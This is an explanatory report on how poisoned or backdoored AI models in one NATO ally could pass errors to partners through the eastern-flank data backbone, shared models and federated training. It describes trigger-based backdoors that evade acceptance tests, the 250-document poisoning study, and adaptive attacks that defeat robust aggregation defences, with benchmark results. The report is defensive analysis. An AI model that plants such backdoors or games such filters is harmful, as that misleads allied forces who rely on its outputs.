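# How One Ally's Corrupted AI System Can Spread Errors to Its Partners

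## What allied forces share, and where a fault can cross

Allied armed forces share information so that one country can act on what another has seen. When a radar in one country detects an aircraft, an air-defence crew in a neighbouring country can prepare to fire at it. Between those two steps, AI software now does some of the work of classifying the object, sorting the reports about it and proposing a response. If one member's AI system gives a wrong result, the connections used to share information also carry that result to the partners, whose own systems may be working correctly. The partners then act on the error, and they cannot inspect the system that produced it.

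How far such an error spreads depends on what the allies send each other and how much the receiver learns about where it came from. NATO's plans for its border with Russia are a useful running example because the officers in charge have described the design publicly and engineers are still building most of it.

### The Eastern Flank Deterrence Initiative

The Eastern Flank Deterrence Initiative (EFDI) is a US Army and NATO plan to defend the alliance's land border, from Finland to Romania, with large numbers of drones, ground sensors and long-range weapons. General Christopher Donahue, who then commanded US Army Europe and Africa, presented it in July 2025 under the name Eastern Flank Deterrence Line. Defense News (2025) reported that the work would start with the Baltic states.

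In *Interview with Sam Rosenberg* (Manea, 2026), Rosenberg, the American lieutenant colonel who led the plan's development, describes a border zone held mainly by machines. Sensors detect an advancing force, cheap drones disrupt it and long-range fire destroys what remains. He expects mostly Finnish, Polish, Baltic, German and Dutch units to run the zone. A "data backbone" would connect the pieces. Each country would keep its data in its own national cloud, but one country could detect a threat and pass the information to a second, which would then fire on evidence it had not gathered.

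Major General Christopher Norrie, the acting commander, described the backbone at a conference in Wiesbaden on 3 December 2026. Adamowski (2026), in *US Army, European allies weaving ‘nation-to-nation kill web’ on NATO’s eastern flank*, quotes him on "one kill web", a network in which any sensor can supply data to any weapon within reach. DeCamp (2026), in *US Army Working To Establish Data-Sharing ‘Kill Web’ Across NATO’s Eastern Flank*, writes for an anti-war site but quotes the speech at greater length. Norrie promised a common data layer with open standards, meaning agreed formats and connections that let programs from different makers read the same information. He also said that every nation would keep ownership and control of its own data. Lithuania, for example, could decide which partners see its radar data, but this control doesn't ensure that the data it shares is free of mistaken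 identifications.

Allied forces first used the network together in June 2026, at a four-day event in Wiesbaden (Stars and Stripes, 2026). Captain Bennett Hellman, a machine-learning engineer with the US command, said that within a week the team had taken in Lithuanian radar data and sent it to the kind of device Finnish platoon leaders would carry. Participants compared the older way of sharing to a telephone switchboard, where every pair of systems needs its own line, and the new one to a radio channel that everybody tunes in to. If each of NATO's 32 countries had one system, linking every pair would take 496 separate lines, while a common channel would need only 32 connections. But separate lines also confine mistakes, because each carries only the data it was built to carry. A common channel removes this accidental barrier, so the alliance has to build deliberate ones.

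The number of participants has grown since. Some weeks before the December conference, developers from 12 countries came to Wiesbaden to connect more systems, according to UA.News' *NATO develops data network for striking targets on eastern flank*, which relays a Breaking Defense report on the conference. Norrie also told the conference about a trial in Romania, where American and allied personnel took four days to join three radars from three manufacturers into one national air picture without modifying the equipment. They also fed the backbone with data from an AN/TPQ-53, a radar designed to locate enemy artillery, so that forces could use it against drones. London Loves Business quotes Norrie's goal as "every sensor and shooter from every nation sharing data".

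The trial is good evidence that engineers can now connect different kinds of sensors quickly. It provides almost no evidence about reliability, since neither account gives an error rate for the merged picture or mentions a test with a faulty radar. The only reference to checking is in Mediafax's *Forțele Terestre Române și armata SUA consolidează apărarea aeriană pe flancul estic*, a Romanian news agency report on American specialists who worked with the Romanian army from 19 to 23 November. The report may concern the same trial, though neither side has linked the two. In it, the army says that command centres can collect, verify and confirm data from the connected radars, but doesn't explain how.

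### What is in use and what is planned

As of December 2026, allied forces use the backbone in trials and exercises, and the continuous network along the border is still planned. Hellman called the backbone a persistent network "for both testing and exercises", and six nations besides the United States had joined by late June. Rosenberg said in July that building it in the Baltic states and Poland was his command's top priority and that work on common technical standards was at an early stage. Major Ben Johnston, a British planning officer, said in June that the allies' technical standards are "not quite met by nation to nation" (Watkins, 2026, *U.S. Army air defenders in Europe talk the Eastern Flank Deterrence Initiative*).

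Some equipment is already in place, including MEROPS, an American system of drones that intercept other drones, which Rosenberg mentions in Poland and Romania. Adamowski (2026) reports in *NATO to launch counter-drone eastern flank deterrence initiative next year* that the initiative as a whole is moving toward an initial operational capability against drones in 2027, the point at which a force can first put a system to real but limited use. Norrie has also added to the 2027 exercises what he calls autonomous kill webs, which join satellites, ground robots and strike drones under one control station.

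The exercises so far provide limited evidence. Carpenter (2026), in *An Army General Talks Fusing Sensors and Shooters on the Eastern Flank*, says that his command used a unified data architecture to join separate command systems and sensors during an April 2026 exercise in Germany, Poland and the United States. He adds that training-range rules often restrict electronic warfare. An exercise under those rules shows less about how reliable shared data is when an enemy jams or deceives the sensors.

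Like EFDI, a European Union project led by the French company Thales shares tactical data between forces (Ruitenberg, 2026, *EU project to link battlefield sensors advances after 8-nation live test*).

### Federated mission networks

NATO had a method for joining national systems well before EFDI. Under Federated Mission Networking, each nation keeps and runs its own networks and agrees with the others on how they will connect for a joint operation. Posey and Stenzel (2024), in *Technology and Trust*, two officers at the US Army War College, explain that the allies raise the standard in "spirals", which are set periods with a specified degree of compatibility for each. Nations test their systems against those requirements every year at an exercise called CWIX. The aim is "day zero" interoperability: forces that can work together from the first day of an operation. The arrangement lets countries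 coordinate without giving up national independence, and the price is that a member mostly knows its partners' systems from the outside. It can confirm that a message arrives in the right format. It usually has no right to open the system that produced the message. (Federated learning, a way of training an AI model jointly, shares only the adjective with these networks.)

### Four kinds of shared material

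Sensor data and tracks make up the fastest traffic. A sensor produces measurements, such as the direction and distance of a radar echo. Software combines these into a track, a continuing record of one object's position, movement and identity. The data and tracks go to air-defence crews, command posts and, in the Finnish case, platoon leaders. Allies see tracks from many sources on a common display, the shared picture. A track can include the name of the unit or system that sent it, and Norrie wants the EFDI network to be "identity-based", a term that in network engineering usually means that each user and device must prove who it is. That protects against impostors but not against errors from a genuine Lithuanian radar with a faulty classifier, and a platoon leader looking at a symbol on a tablet will rarely see the radar echo it is based on.

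Romania has used an artillery-locating radar against drones, and a receiver who knows only that "a radar" reported the object cannot judge whether that radar was good at detecting drones. Provenance, the record of where an item came from and what was done to it, would have to include the kind of sensor and the processing as well as the sender's name.

Finished intelligence reports travel more slowly and carry more interpretation. An analyst, increasingly with AI help, combines several sources into a judgement, and the report goes to allied headquarters and partner agencies. Intelligence services often obscure a report's origin to protect their sources, so a partner may learn which agency wrote it and how confident that agency was, but little about who or what supplied the facts. Posey and Stenzel note that national caveats, the restrictions that a member places on what it shares, will force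 some data in a common cloud to pass through "gates". A gate that removes sensitive detail can also remove information that would have exposed an error.

Sensor data can also feed into reports, so a wrong track can turn up later in one. In an October 2025 article carried by Military Times, Brigadier General Curtis King, who commands American air defences in Europe, said his staff wanted sensor data to reach intelligence and artillery organisations as well as air defenders.

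Trained models are the least visible of the things allies share. A model is a large set of numbers, adjusted through training until the system gives useful answers, such as labelling an image "truck" or "tank". An ally may send a partner the finished model, or only an update containing the changes that training on its own data would make to a shared model. The receiving force can test the model's accuracy on its own examples. But it cannot tell from the numbers what data the model was trained on, so it must largely trust the sender's description. Posey and Stenzel recommend that allied countries and their industries share algorithms and standardised data sets. However, the public descriptions of EFDI concern shared data, and none mentions a model that the allies train together. This route is therefore hypothetical for now and concerns systems that the alliance may build.

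Shared software platforms are further along. The Maven Smart System, from the American company Palantir, uses AI to analyse large amounts of data and help commanders decide. United24 Media reports, based on remarks by Donahue, that NATO has already procured it. Lieutenant General Charles Costanza of the US Army's V Corps told Defense News, in an interview that appeared in the same Military Times article, that the Army and NATO partners were incorporating it into the defence of the eastern flank. Neither officer said how many national forces run Maven themselves and how many only see its results at a NATO headquarters, which would greatly affect how widely a fault in it would spread. Antena 3's *NATO ridică o nouă „Cortină de Fier”, cu inteligență artificială* reports, from planning documents obtained by the German newspaper BILD, that EFDI would use systems from Palantir and other large Western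 contractors.

Another supplier, the American company Anduril, has used its Lattice software to link Estonian radars with a Ukrainian-designed network of acoustic sensors. The setup took 48 hours, according to an ASDNews article (2025) that reads like the company's own account.

A platform's supplier sends the same program and updates to every customer. Each customer knows the supplier's name and the version number, but the contract determines whether it can examine the code. Hellman describes the EFDI backbone as a "common open-source architecture", which would let every member read the connecting software, but an AI model attached to it would remain as opaque as before. Updates will probably also come faster. Rosenberg wants to replace years-long acquisition cycles with software and hardware updates that reach the troops in weeks, which would give each nation less time to test what it receives.

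### Attack, honest error and outdated data

A corrupted output is a wrong result from an AI system, such as an identification, a track, a report or a recommendation, whether an attack or an accidental fault caused it. The definition covers both causes because the wrong symbol looks the same on the screen either way, so the receiver usually cannot tell them apart.

Poisoning is an attack in which somebody deliberately alters the data or updates from which a model learns, so that the model later gives wrong results. It is one way to plant a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. Without the trigger the model performs normally, so ordinary testing tends to miss the backdoor. Poisoning can also make a model worse overall, which its owner is more likely to notice.

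An honest error is one that nobody intended. The training images may have lacked snow, or two countries may use the same data field to mean different things. Posey and Stenzel warn that machine learning on badly prepared data can be "woefully incorrect", and Johnston's remark about unmet standards suggests there are many opportunities for such mistakes. Honest errors can be systematic and dangerous, but they are not timed to do the most harm, as an attacker's can be.

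Outdated data was once correct. For example, a display may still show a vehicle at a crossroads at one o'clock because it was there at noon, even though no model has failed and nobody has tampered with anything. A reliable time stamp exposes this problem, provided it records when the sensor made the observation and not when the last system forwarded it. Time stamps don't expose poisoning, because a poisoned model can produce a wrong answer with a current time stamp.

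A compromised member is an ally whose system sends corrupted outputs. The term does not imply bad faith. In most relevant situations, the ally does not know about the corruption, and its officers sincerely vouch for the data.

### From one member's model to a partner's decision

Suppose country A's drone classification model labels a friendly drone as hostile. Country B has working systems and a crew with an interceptor ready. The example is invented, but its steps follow the arrangement Rosenberg and Norrie describe.

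In the simplest case, the label travels with a track. A's command system labels the track "hostile" and publishes it to the data layer, where it crosses from A's national cloud to B's. B's software then fuses the track with data from B's own sensors, and B's crew sees one symbol and decides what to do. If A has already merged several radars into a national picture, as in the Romanian trial that Norrie described, fusion also happens before the track crosses the border. B receives the merged result and is less likely to notice if two of A's radars disagreed.

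The same label may also enter a report. An analyst in A, or an AI system that drafts for the analyst, writes that hostile drones are active in the area. A's officials approve the report's release to B, where an analyst cites it in another report. B's report can then be sent to country C or back to A, where it looks like a second source. Treating repeated copies of one source as independent confirmation is called double counting.

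When allies share a model, the fault crosses the border long before it causes an error. A sends B the classifier itself, perhaps months before any drone appears. When one does, B's own computer wrongly labels it hostile, using images from B's own camera. A filter on incoming tracks would not catch this error, because no faulty track came from A. If B's crew telephones A to compare results, they will match because both countries use the same classifier.

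If A and B use a common platform, a fault can reach both without A sending B anything. The supplier delivers the same faulty update to each country, and both systems fail in the same way. Engineers call this a common-mode failure, meaning that one fault appears in several systems at once because they share a component, a supplier or data. Cutting the link between A and B would not remove the fault from either system.

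### Whether it has happened

None of the public accounts of EFDI, Maven or federated networking described above contains a confirmed case of a poisoned AI system spreading errors from one ally to another. This is little reassurance, because the accounts are mostly progress reports from armies and suppliers, or journalism from defence conferences, and none is an investigation of an incident. A force that discovered such a fault in its own system would also have strong reasons to keep it from its partners and the public. Still, nobody has publicly demonstrated the danger, and the route from A to B set out here is an inference from the design of the network.

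## How one member's AI system is corrupted without its owner noticing

In the example above, country A's drone classifier labelled a friendly drone as hostile. To build such a classifier, developers collect images and have people label each one "friendly" or "hostile". Training software then adjusts the model's numbers, called weights, to fit those labels. Many developers save time by starting from a model that another organisation has trained. Once in service, the classifier processes new camera images every day, and engineers occasionally retrain it. An attacker can interfere at any of these stages, and what A's officers could notice depends on the stage.

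### Five ways in

*Data Poisoning Primer* (Hershkovitz, 2026), a memorandum for the Tel Aviv national-security research institute INSS, surveys these entry points. The military examples taken from it here are illustrations and do not describe real incidents.

An attacker can first corrupt a system while its training data is being collected. Developers who lack data use public collections or buy from brokers, and an attacker who gets altered images into such a collection changes what the model learns. In one of Hershkovitz's examples, a satellite-image tool learns to call any ship with a certain painted symbol "friendly". This is one false association among a great many correct ones, so the engineers see training end normally with the usual accuracy. Cleaning the data may even help the attacker, because the software that standardises images can also smooth away small irregularities that would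 have exposed the altered ones. Corrections at the source may also come too late. Developers of language models train on periodic snapshots of Wikipedia, so a false sentence can be removed from the website but remain in the snapshot for years.

Labels are a separate weak point because outside workers often attach them. If some of those workers label enemy vehicles as civilian trucks, the trained model under-reports threats. An owner who rechecks a sample of the labels has a fair chance of catching this, since the pictures and labels visibly don't match. But if the same workers also mislabelled the test images, the test counts the model's mistakes as correct. An attacker can also be subtler, altering the picture slightly but keeping the correct label, so that a reviewer who compares the two finds nothing wrong.

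Hershkovitz infers that 3 to 5 per cent of labellers, acting together, could significantly change a model's behaviour. The inference rests partly on a study of Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, where 25 to 35 per cent of responses looked suspicious or unreliable. That study measured bad work in general, not sabotage, so the 3 to 5 per cent figure is a rough guess.

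When A obtains a model from outside, the weights may already contain the fault. Even access to the training data might not help A's engineers find it, because an attacker who edits the weights directly leaves no poisoned examples. Hershkovitz describes attackers who upload doctored models to public libraries under almost the same name as a well-known model. A's engineers then fine-tune the model, training it further on a smaller set of their own images. It learns the task quickly and scores well, as they had hoped.

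Later updates can corrupt the system in the same ways. The new data set is usually smaller and more specialised than the original, and A may receive part of it from contractors or user feedback. If A trains a model jointly with its allies, their updates are another source. After an update, the owner sees a new version number and perhaps a small change in accuracy, which any retraining can cause.

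In March 2016, Twitter users fed racist and inflammatory messages to Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from its conversations, and the company shut it down within days. This well-known case of corruption through continued learning was obvious at once because Tay became offensive in ordinary conversation, whereas a backdoor causes no visible change in ordinary use.

An attacker can corrupt a system's live data without changing the model's weights. They can feed a working classifier misleading camera images, or plant a false document in the archive where a text system looks up facts. Strictly speaking, this isn't poisoning, because the model doesn't learn from the false material. The owner of a text system sees a fluent answer, often with a source attached. An analyst who opens the source may discover the problem, and deleting the document then repairs the system. But Hershkovitz points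 out that deleting it is no longer enough once engineers retrain the model on the same archive, because the false claim becomes part of the weights.

There is evidence for this last route, though from civilian systems. ExecutiveGov, a news site about US government contracting, refers to research by the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, which found that popular chatbots cite websites of the pro-Russian Pravda network. This propaganda is openly published and has no hidden trigger, but the finding shows that material written by a hostile party can reach users through a system whose developers never chose to include it.

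### The 250-document experiment

The largest published experiment on how much poisoned material an attacker needs dates from October 2025. Its researchers came mainly from Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models; the UK government's AI Security Institute; and the Alan Turing Institute, a British research centre for data science and AI.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained 72 language models from scratch. The models had 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters, and larger models were trained on proportionally more text. The researchers mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into that text. Each poisoned document contained an ordinary passage, then the trigger (the word "SUDO" in angle brackets), then random words. After training, the researchers had the models continue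 300 ordinary passages, both with the trigger at the end and without it.

A hundred documents weren't enough for any model. With 250, models of all four sizes produced gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise. The researchers measured the gibberish by its perplexity, which rises as text becomes harder to predict. They counted a rise of 50 as clear damage, and the successful attacks ended above 200.

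Surprisingly, extra clean text gave no protection. The 250 poisoned documents made up 0.00016 per cent of the largest model's training text, but the model still broke down in the same way as one trained on a twentieth as much text. Earlier researchers had assumed that an attacker must control a fixed share of the data, such as 0.1 per cent. At that share, an attack on the 13-billion-parameter model would have required about 155,000 documents of the same average length.

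The experiment used text and no images or radar data, so it does not show that 250 altered images could make a targeting system misidentify one kind of drone. Anthropic explains that the team chose gibberish because it is easy to measure, and that nobody knows whether the pattern holds for more complex behaviour, such as writing flawed code, which earlier work had found harder to plant. To produce gibberish, a model only has to abandon its normal behaviour, and any nonsense will do. A backdoored drone classifier would have to recognise a particular mark in different light and from different angles, then produce one specific wrong label without changing its other labels.

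Two further experiments by Souly and colleagues narrow the gap a little. In one, a model switched from English to German after the trigger. In the other, they fine-tuned a chat model to answer harmful requests when the trigger was present and refuse them otherwise. In both cases the number of poisoned examples mattered far more than their share, even when the clean examples in the second experiment rose from 1,000 to 100,000. This general rule therefore has broader support than the figure of 250, but it can't be used to work out how many poisoned examples a subtler fault would need.

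Other writers have overstated the result. ExecutiveGov reports that 250 documents can plant a backdoor in a language model "of any size", but the largest model tested had 13 billion parameters. Hershkovitz cites the study as showing that such backdoors survive fine-tuning, but Souly and colleagues did not test whether a backdoor from the original training survives the realistic further training that turns a raw model into a usable assistant. They call earlier findings on this inconclusive. In their German experiment, further training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor.

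According to Anthropic, an attacker's main difficulty is getting any documents into the training set, rather than the number of documents needed. Somebody who wants to influence a language model trained on the public web can publish a web page and hope that developers collect it. A classifier trained on A's own radar recordings is much harder to reach, and the attacker would probably need an insider or a compromised supplier.

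### Why the acceptance test looks fine

Suppose A's army tests its drone classifier on 10,000 images before putting it into service. The classifier labels 9,500 of them correctly, so its accuracy is 95 per cent. Now suppose the classifier also has a backdoor that makes it label any drone with a certain sticker "friendly". None of the test images shows the sticker, so the backdoor never activates. The classifier gets the same 9,500 images right, and its accuracy is still 95 per cent.

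A larger test doesn't help if none of its images show the sticker either. Even if a few did, the resulting errors would be hard to notice in the score. If ten of 10,000 randomly chosen test images showed the sticker and the classifier got all ten wrong, its accuracy would fall from 95 to about 94.9 per cent. That drop is smaller than the roughly 0.2 percentage points by which chance alone typically shifts the result.

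In practice, poisoning may also change a model's ordinary answers slightly. Hershkovitz reports that effective attacks keep accuracy on clean data within about 1 per cent of an unpoisoned model's. But A has no clean copy of the classifier for comparison, so its officers see only a single score that meets the requirement.

The trigger is hard to guess because a similar one may have no effect. Souly and colleagues also tried triggers that resembled the real one, and their models mostly behaved normally. If image classifiers respond similarly, a tester who suspects a sticker but tries the wrong design would see a correct answer and move on. Accuracy is an average over the situations that the testers thought to include, and an attacker can choose one that they didn't. Finding an unknown trigger takes other kinds of tests, which a partner also needs when deciding whether to trust a model it has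 received.

### A new threat or a familiar one

Hershkovitz regards poisoning as a serious national-security threat and the defences against it as weak. Governments and armies depend on data and models they don't fully control, so an attacker may not need to break into a classified system. Screening methods have difficulty detecting poisoned data that looks valid, and audits and repairs are expensive. A planted fault can also lie dormant until a crisis. Hershkovitz therefore advises officials to assume some poisoning will happen and prepare procedures for working with outputs that may be wrong.

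This account of what attackers could do is sound, but there is less evidence of what they have done. The memorandum opens with four cases. Tay and the Pravda network involved real hostile users, but neither involved a hidden trigger. The case of Wikipedia and LAION, a large collection of web images, draws on research into whether such attacks are feasible. In the fourth, researchers showed in 2018 that altered patient data could mislead a model for dosing the blood thinner warfarin. None of the four is a backdoor in a military system, and Hershkovitz concedes that attacks on the training of language models already in service remain "largely theoretical".

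The memorandum's claim that many detectors do little better than chance also needs qualifying, because it is based on a study of AI tools that write computer code. The claim may hold for drone classifiers, but somebody would have to test that.

Kunertova (2026) reaches a calmer conclusion in *How NATO can integrate AI to prevail in future algorithmic warfare*, an Atlantic Council study made with NATO's Office of the Chief Scientist. She finds that military AI brings no fundamentally new kinds of vulnerability compared with existing cyber risks. The consequences change, however, because interference with data or models could impair NATO's ability to see, decide and act once its operations depend on them. She treats poisoned training data as one method among several, alongside stealing weights, deceiving sensors and damaging data centres. She still considers people the weakest element because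 they fall for phishing and lose skills as they delegate work to machines.

Her comparison with older cyber risks works well for the entry points. Bribed contractors and doctored downloads existed long before drone classifiers, and armies can counter them with familiar measures, such as restricting access to the data and vetting suppliers. I think the comparison works less well for recovery after a successful attack. With ordinary malicious software, investigators can often find the offending code and restore a clean copy. A backdoor is spread through the model's weights, so there is no line of code to find, and restoring the original model doesn't help if it already contained the backdoor. A would have to retrain the model on data it can trust, which it may not be able to identify. The study relied on documents, interviews, a workshop and scenarios, and its summary reports no experiments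 on models.

So Kunertova and Hershkovitz disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Much of the prevention is ordinary security work, as Kunertova says, but Hershkovitz is right that an owner has few good ways to find out whether it failed.

Neither study deals much with whether a state would choose data poisoning over simpler weapons. In the Lieber Institute's *Data Poisoning as a Covert Weapon* (2025), Major Aaron Conti, a US Army lawyer, argues that the United States should secretly poison the military AI of adversaries such as China and Russia, in peacetime if necessary. He expects them to attempt the same, and considers American systems particularly exposed because they rely on open-source, commercial and foreign data. His article is advocacy, written in a personal capacity, and is not evidence that any state has done this. He says corrupted data may make errors more likely, but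 rejects the idea that it would "ensure misidentification". He thinks the most reliable approach, though also the riskiest, would be to recruit an engineer on the other side.

### Sabotage that looks like a breakdown

Kunertova argues that as military AI systems grow more complex, accidents become a normal part of their operation, and foreign interference becomes harder to tell from system failure.

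The drone classifier is 95 per cent accurate, so it gets about one image in 20 wrong. When A's officers learn that it has called a hostile drone friendly, they see the kind of error they already expect. Somebody will blame the snow, the new camera or last month's update, and one of these explanations will usually be correct. To suspect sabotage, an investigator would have to notice that the classifier fails unusually often on drones with a particular sticker, and nobody has been recording which drones have stickers.

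A will probably log the incident as a technical fault and perhaps schedule retraining. It has no reason to warn B, which may be receiving the classifier's labels or running a copy of the same model.

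## Models that allies train together, exchange or buy from one supplier

Country A has logged its classifier's mistake as a technical fault and told nobody. If A also trains a model jointly with its allies, its next contribution can introduce the fault into a model that all of them will use. The fault can also reach B when A gives B a finished model, when B trains its own model on answers from A's model, or when one company supplies models to both countries.

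Public evidence for these routes is uneven. Allied forces have exchanged finished models in trials, and they plan to buy equipment from each other's suppliers. Joint training is still mainly a subject of research, but researchers have measured how faults spread through it more closely than through the other two routes.

### How partners train one model without pooling their data

Allies often cannot put their training data in one place. *Federated Learning for Coalition Operations* (Verma, Calo and colleagues, 2019) points out that the files may be too large to send or may reveal sensitive details about the equipment that collected them. Federated learning avoids this problem by having allies exchange models instead of data.

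A central computer, called the aggregator, sends every partner the same starting model. Each partner trains its copy on its own images, which changes the model's parameters, or weights. The partner then sends back the changed model, or only the changes, but not the images. The aggregator combines what the partners send into a new joint model and sends it out for the next round. Training continues until the model stops improving or the partners have completed an agreed number of rounds.

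The rule for combining the contributions is called aggregation. The standard one, federated averaging, adds up the partners' models, each multiplied by its share of the data:

new value = (n₁/n) × w₁ + (n₂/n) × w₂ + … + (n_K/n) × w_K

Here w₁ is the first partner's value for a parameter, n₁ is the number of examples that partner trained on, n is the total number of examples for all partners and K is the number of partners. A partner with 6,000 of 10,000 images has a share of 0.6. The aggregator repeats the calculation for every parameter, and there may be millions.

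Suppose five partners with equal amounts of data each send a value for one parameter. Four send 0.9, 1.0, 1.0 and 1.1. The fifth has a corrupted system and sends −9. The average is (0.9 + 1.0 + 1.0 + 1.1 − 9) / 5 = −1.0. Without the fifth partner it would have been 1.0, so one contribution has reversed the sign of a parameter in the model that all five receive.

The damage grows with the corrupted partner's share of the data. If the fifth partner had half the data and the others an eighth each, the average would be −4.0. The aggregator also has to rely on each partner's own report of how much data it used, because the data never leaves that partner's country.

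### Rules that limit one partner's influence

Other aggregation rules are less sensitive to extreme values. One is the median, the middle value after sorting. In the example, the sorted values are −9, 0.9, 1.0, 1.0 and 1.1, so the median is 1.0, and it would still be 1.0 if the corrupted partner had sent −9 million.

A trimmed mean drops the highest and lowest values and averages the rest. Here it drops the −9, but also the 1.1 from an honest participant, which leaves (0.9 + 1.0 + 1.0) / 3, or about 0.97.

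Distance-based rules compare partners' whole contributions instead of one parameter at a time. A well-known rule, Krum, measures how far each contribution lies from its nearest neighbours and keeps the one with the closest neighbours. If Krum uses the two nearest neighbours in the example, each of the 1.0s has neighbours at distances of 0 and 0.1. The −9 has neighbours at 9.9 and 10, so Krum selects 1.0. A variant, Multi-Krum, averages several of the best-scoring contributions.

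All these rules treat whatever most partners send as normal, so they need an honest majority. If three of the five partners sent −9, the median would be −9. Krum's condition is slightly stricter. *Hammer and Anvil* (Fenaux, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives it as 2m + 2 < n, where m is the number of corrupted partners and n now stands for the total number of partners. With five partners, Krum can tolerate one corrupted member, and with NATO's 32 it can tolerate 14. With three partners it can't tolerate any, although a median can still tolerate one. A small group of close allies therefore has fewer ways to protect a joint model than a large alliance.

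### Small shifts and unusual partners

A careful attacker can shift the result even when most partners are honest. Suppose the fifth partner sends 0.9 instead of −9. An honest partner has sent the same value, so a rule that uses only the values can't distinguish the two. The trimmed mean is again 0.97, slightly below the 1.0 that the four honest partners would have reached alone.

A shift of 0.03 in one parameter is harmless, but an attacker can shift many parameters slightly in every round. These shifts all serve the same purpose, while the honest partners' deviations partly cancel out. A backdoor also requires less change than general sabotage, since the model has to behave differently only when the trigger is present. Fenaux and colleagues argue that this limit applies to every filter of this kind, because any filter that lets the model learn at all will also let through a backdoor update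 that is close enough to the honest ones.

The opposite mistake is to reject an honest partner. Suppose all five partners are honest, but four trained on open farmland and the fifth on snow-covered forest. For a parameter that helps to recognise vehicles against snow, the fifth sends 3.0 while the others send the same values as before. The plain average is 1.4, but the median is 1.0 and the trimmed mean is 1.03. The robust rules discard most of what the fifth partner learned about snow, even though that knowledge was a good reason to include it.

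Such differences are normal between allies. Verma and colleagues expect partners to use cameras with different resolutions, call the same object by different names, and record some types of object that no other partner has. A strict filter would reject these contributions, but one loose enough to keep them would also be easier for an attacker to get past.

### Early research for a British-American coalition

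In the 2010s, the US Army Research Laboratory and the UK Ministry of Defence sponsored research on these problems through a programme called DAIS ITA. Verma and colleagues in the programme describe partners that either pool their training data or exchange models through a "fusion server". In their example, the server is in the United States.

The researchers illustrate how unusual data affects a joint model with an electronic component that three sites measure under different conditions. Each site fits a curve to its own measurements, and none of the curves fully describes the component. Averaging the three models also gives a poor result. The researchers get a much closer fit when the sites exchange a few samples, or when they use each site's model only for the conditions it covered. All three sites are honest, so the exercise does not show how well either remedy would work against an attack.

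Verma and colleagues also derive a rule for when a country should accept its partners' data. The enlarged data set is worth having if it contains more correct examples than the country had before:

Q_new × (1 − v_new) > Q_old × (1 − v_old)

Q is the number of examples and v is the fraction that are wrong. A country with 10,000 images, 2 per cent of them wrong, has 9,800 correct ones. If the pooled set has 30,000 images, 5 per cent of them wrong, it has 28,500 correct ones, so the country should agree to pool its images.

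This is sensible for honest errors, but the rule is based on how many examples are wrong, not on what they teach the model. Even 250 poisoned images, the number used in Souly and colleagues' language-model experiment, would make up less than 1 per cent of the pooled set and barely affect the calculation. To guard against hostile data, Verma and colleagues suggest accepting material only from partners whose trustworthiness exceeds a threshold. A compromised member would probably pass, because its allies have good reasons to trust it.

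Other DAIS researchers did test attacks, according to DAIS ITA's summary of their work, *Model Poisoning Attacks and Defences in Federated Learning*. They manipulated a model's parameters so that the joint model misclassified chosen inputs while the attack stayed hard to notice, then tried the attack in a network where partners exchange models directly. *Model poisoning attacks against distributed machine learning systems* (Tomsett, Chan and Chakraborty, 2019) also presented results for networks without a central aggregator.

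The programme's proposed defence keeps only the largest changes in each update and limits the update's overall size. DAIS ITA rated the work at readiness level 3, a laboratory proof of concept on the usual nine-step scale. The summary contains no success rates, so it is mainly useful as evidence that researchers working for two allied governments had recognised this danger by 2019.

It also recommends secure aggregation, a family of cryptographic methods that typically show the aggregator only the sum of the updates. This protects each partner's secrets, but a median or distance-based rule can't be applied without the individual updates. An alliance that wants both secrecy and such a rule would need a more complicated scheme, or would have to decide which matters more.

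### Attackers who know the defence

Fenaux and colleagues tested 13 existing defences with 20 participants, against an attacker who knows the aggregation rule and its settings and sees every honest update before sending its own. Most real attackers are much weaker. This one broke all 13 defences with at most four corrupted participants, and some with only one. Four is well within the honest-majority condition, under which Krum should tolerate eight.

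The researchers attribute the failures to the size of the attacker's change. Filters stop large changes but miss small ones. Further training on clean data removes a faint backdoor but can't remove a strong one without damaging the model. An attacker who knows which type of defence is in use can therefore choose a change of the size it handles poorly.

Their solution uses both, with the aggregator first filtering the updates and then briefly training the joint model on a small set of trusted examples. The three best combinations withstood every attack the researchers tried, including those by the attacker with full information. This is the most encouraging result for joint training so far, though the researchers tested their own defence and another team may still defeat it.

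An alliance would also have to find the trusted examples. Fenaux and colleagues used 2,000 images, or 4 per cent of the total, fewer than the 2,400 an average participant held. They suggest that a trusted participant could supply these images. But the allies can't be sure which of them is uncorrupted, and the method assumes that the clean examples resemble every participant's data. If the trusted country has only farmland images, the extra training might remove both the backdoor and some of what the model learned about snow.

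### Training without a central server

A central aggregator gives one country a great deal of control, and if its server is corrupted, every partner receives a bad model. The alternative is decentralised federated learning, in which each member exchanges models directly with some of the others, called its neighbours, then combines their models and mixes the result with its own. This removes the central point of failure, but it also means that no one can compare all the updates.

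*BackDFL* (Bouchiha, Blanc and Han, 2026) presents a benchmark for attacks on groups whose members exchange models. In the standard test, 20 members each exchange models with ten neighbours. Three of the members are malicious and poison a quarter of their own training data. The paper tests 13 defences against three adaptive or stealthy attacks, first when all members have similar data and then when each has a different mix of classes.

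The results below are for the strongest attack, IBA, on photographs of traffic signs. Attack success is the share of images containing the trigger that the worst-affected honest member's model assigns to the attacker's chosen class.

| Defence | Attack success, similar data | Attack success, differing data | Lowest accuracy of an honest member, differing data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trimmed mean | 66.7% | 66.4% | 94.1% |
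| Multi-Krum | 4.6% | 84.1% | 92.2% |
| FLAME | 10.0% | 67.9% | 93.7% |
| ABALANCE | 8.2% | 37.0% | 92.9% |
| UBAR | 4.6% | 40.2% | 83.0% |

Multi-Krum almost completely stops the attack when all members have similar data, but it fails when their data differ, because it relies on honest updates being close together. FLAME, which groups similar updates and limits their size, fails in the same way, though less badly. Ordinary accuracy stays above 92 per cent with both defences, so the members would have little reason to suspect anything.

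UBAR, a strict filter, limits the attack to 40.2 per cent, but at least one honest member's accuracy on normal images drops to 83.0 per cent, compared with 93.3 per cent when the data are similar. In another test, using smartphone sensor data, Bouchiha and colleagues attribute a similar loss to UBAR wrongly rejecting honest updates.

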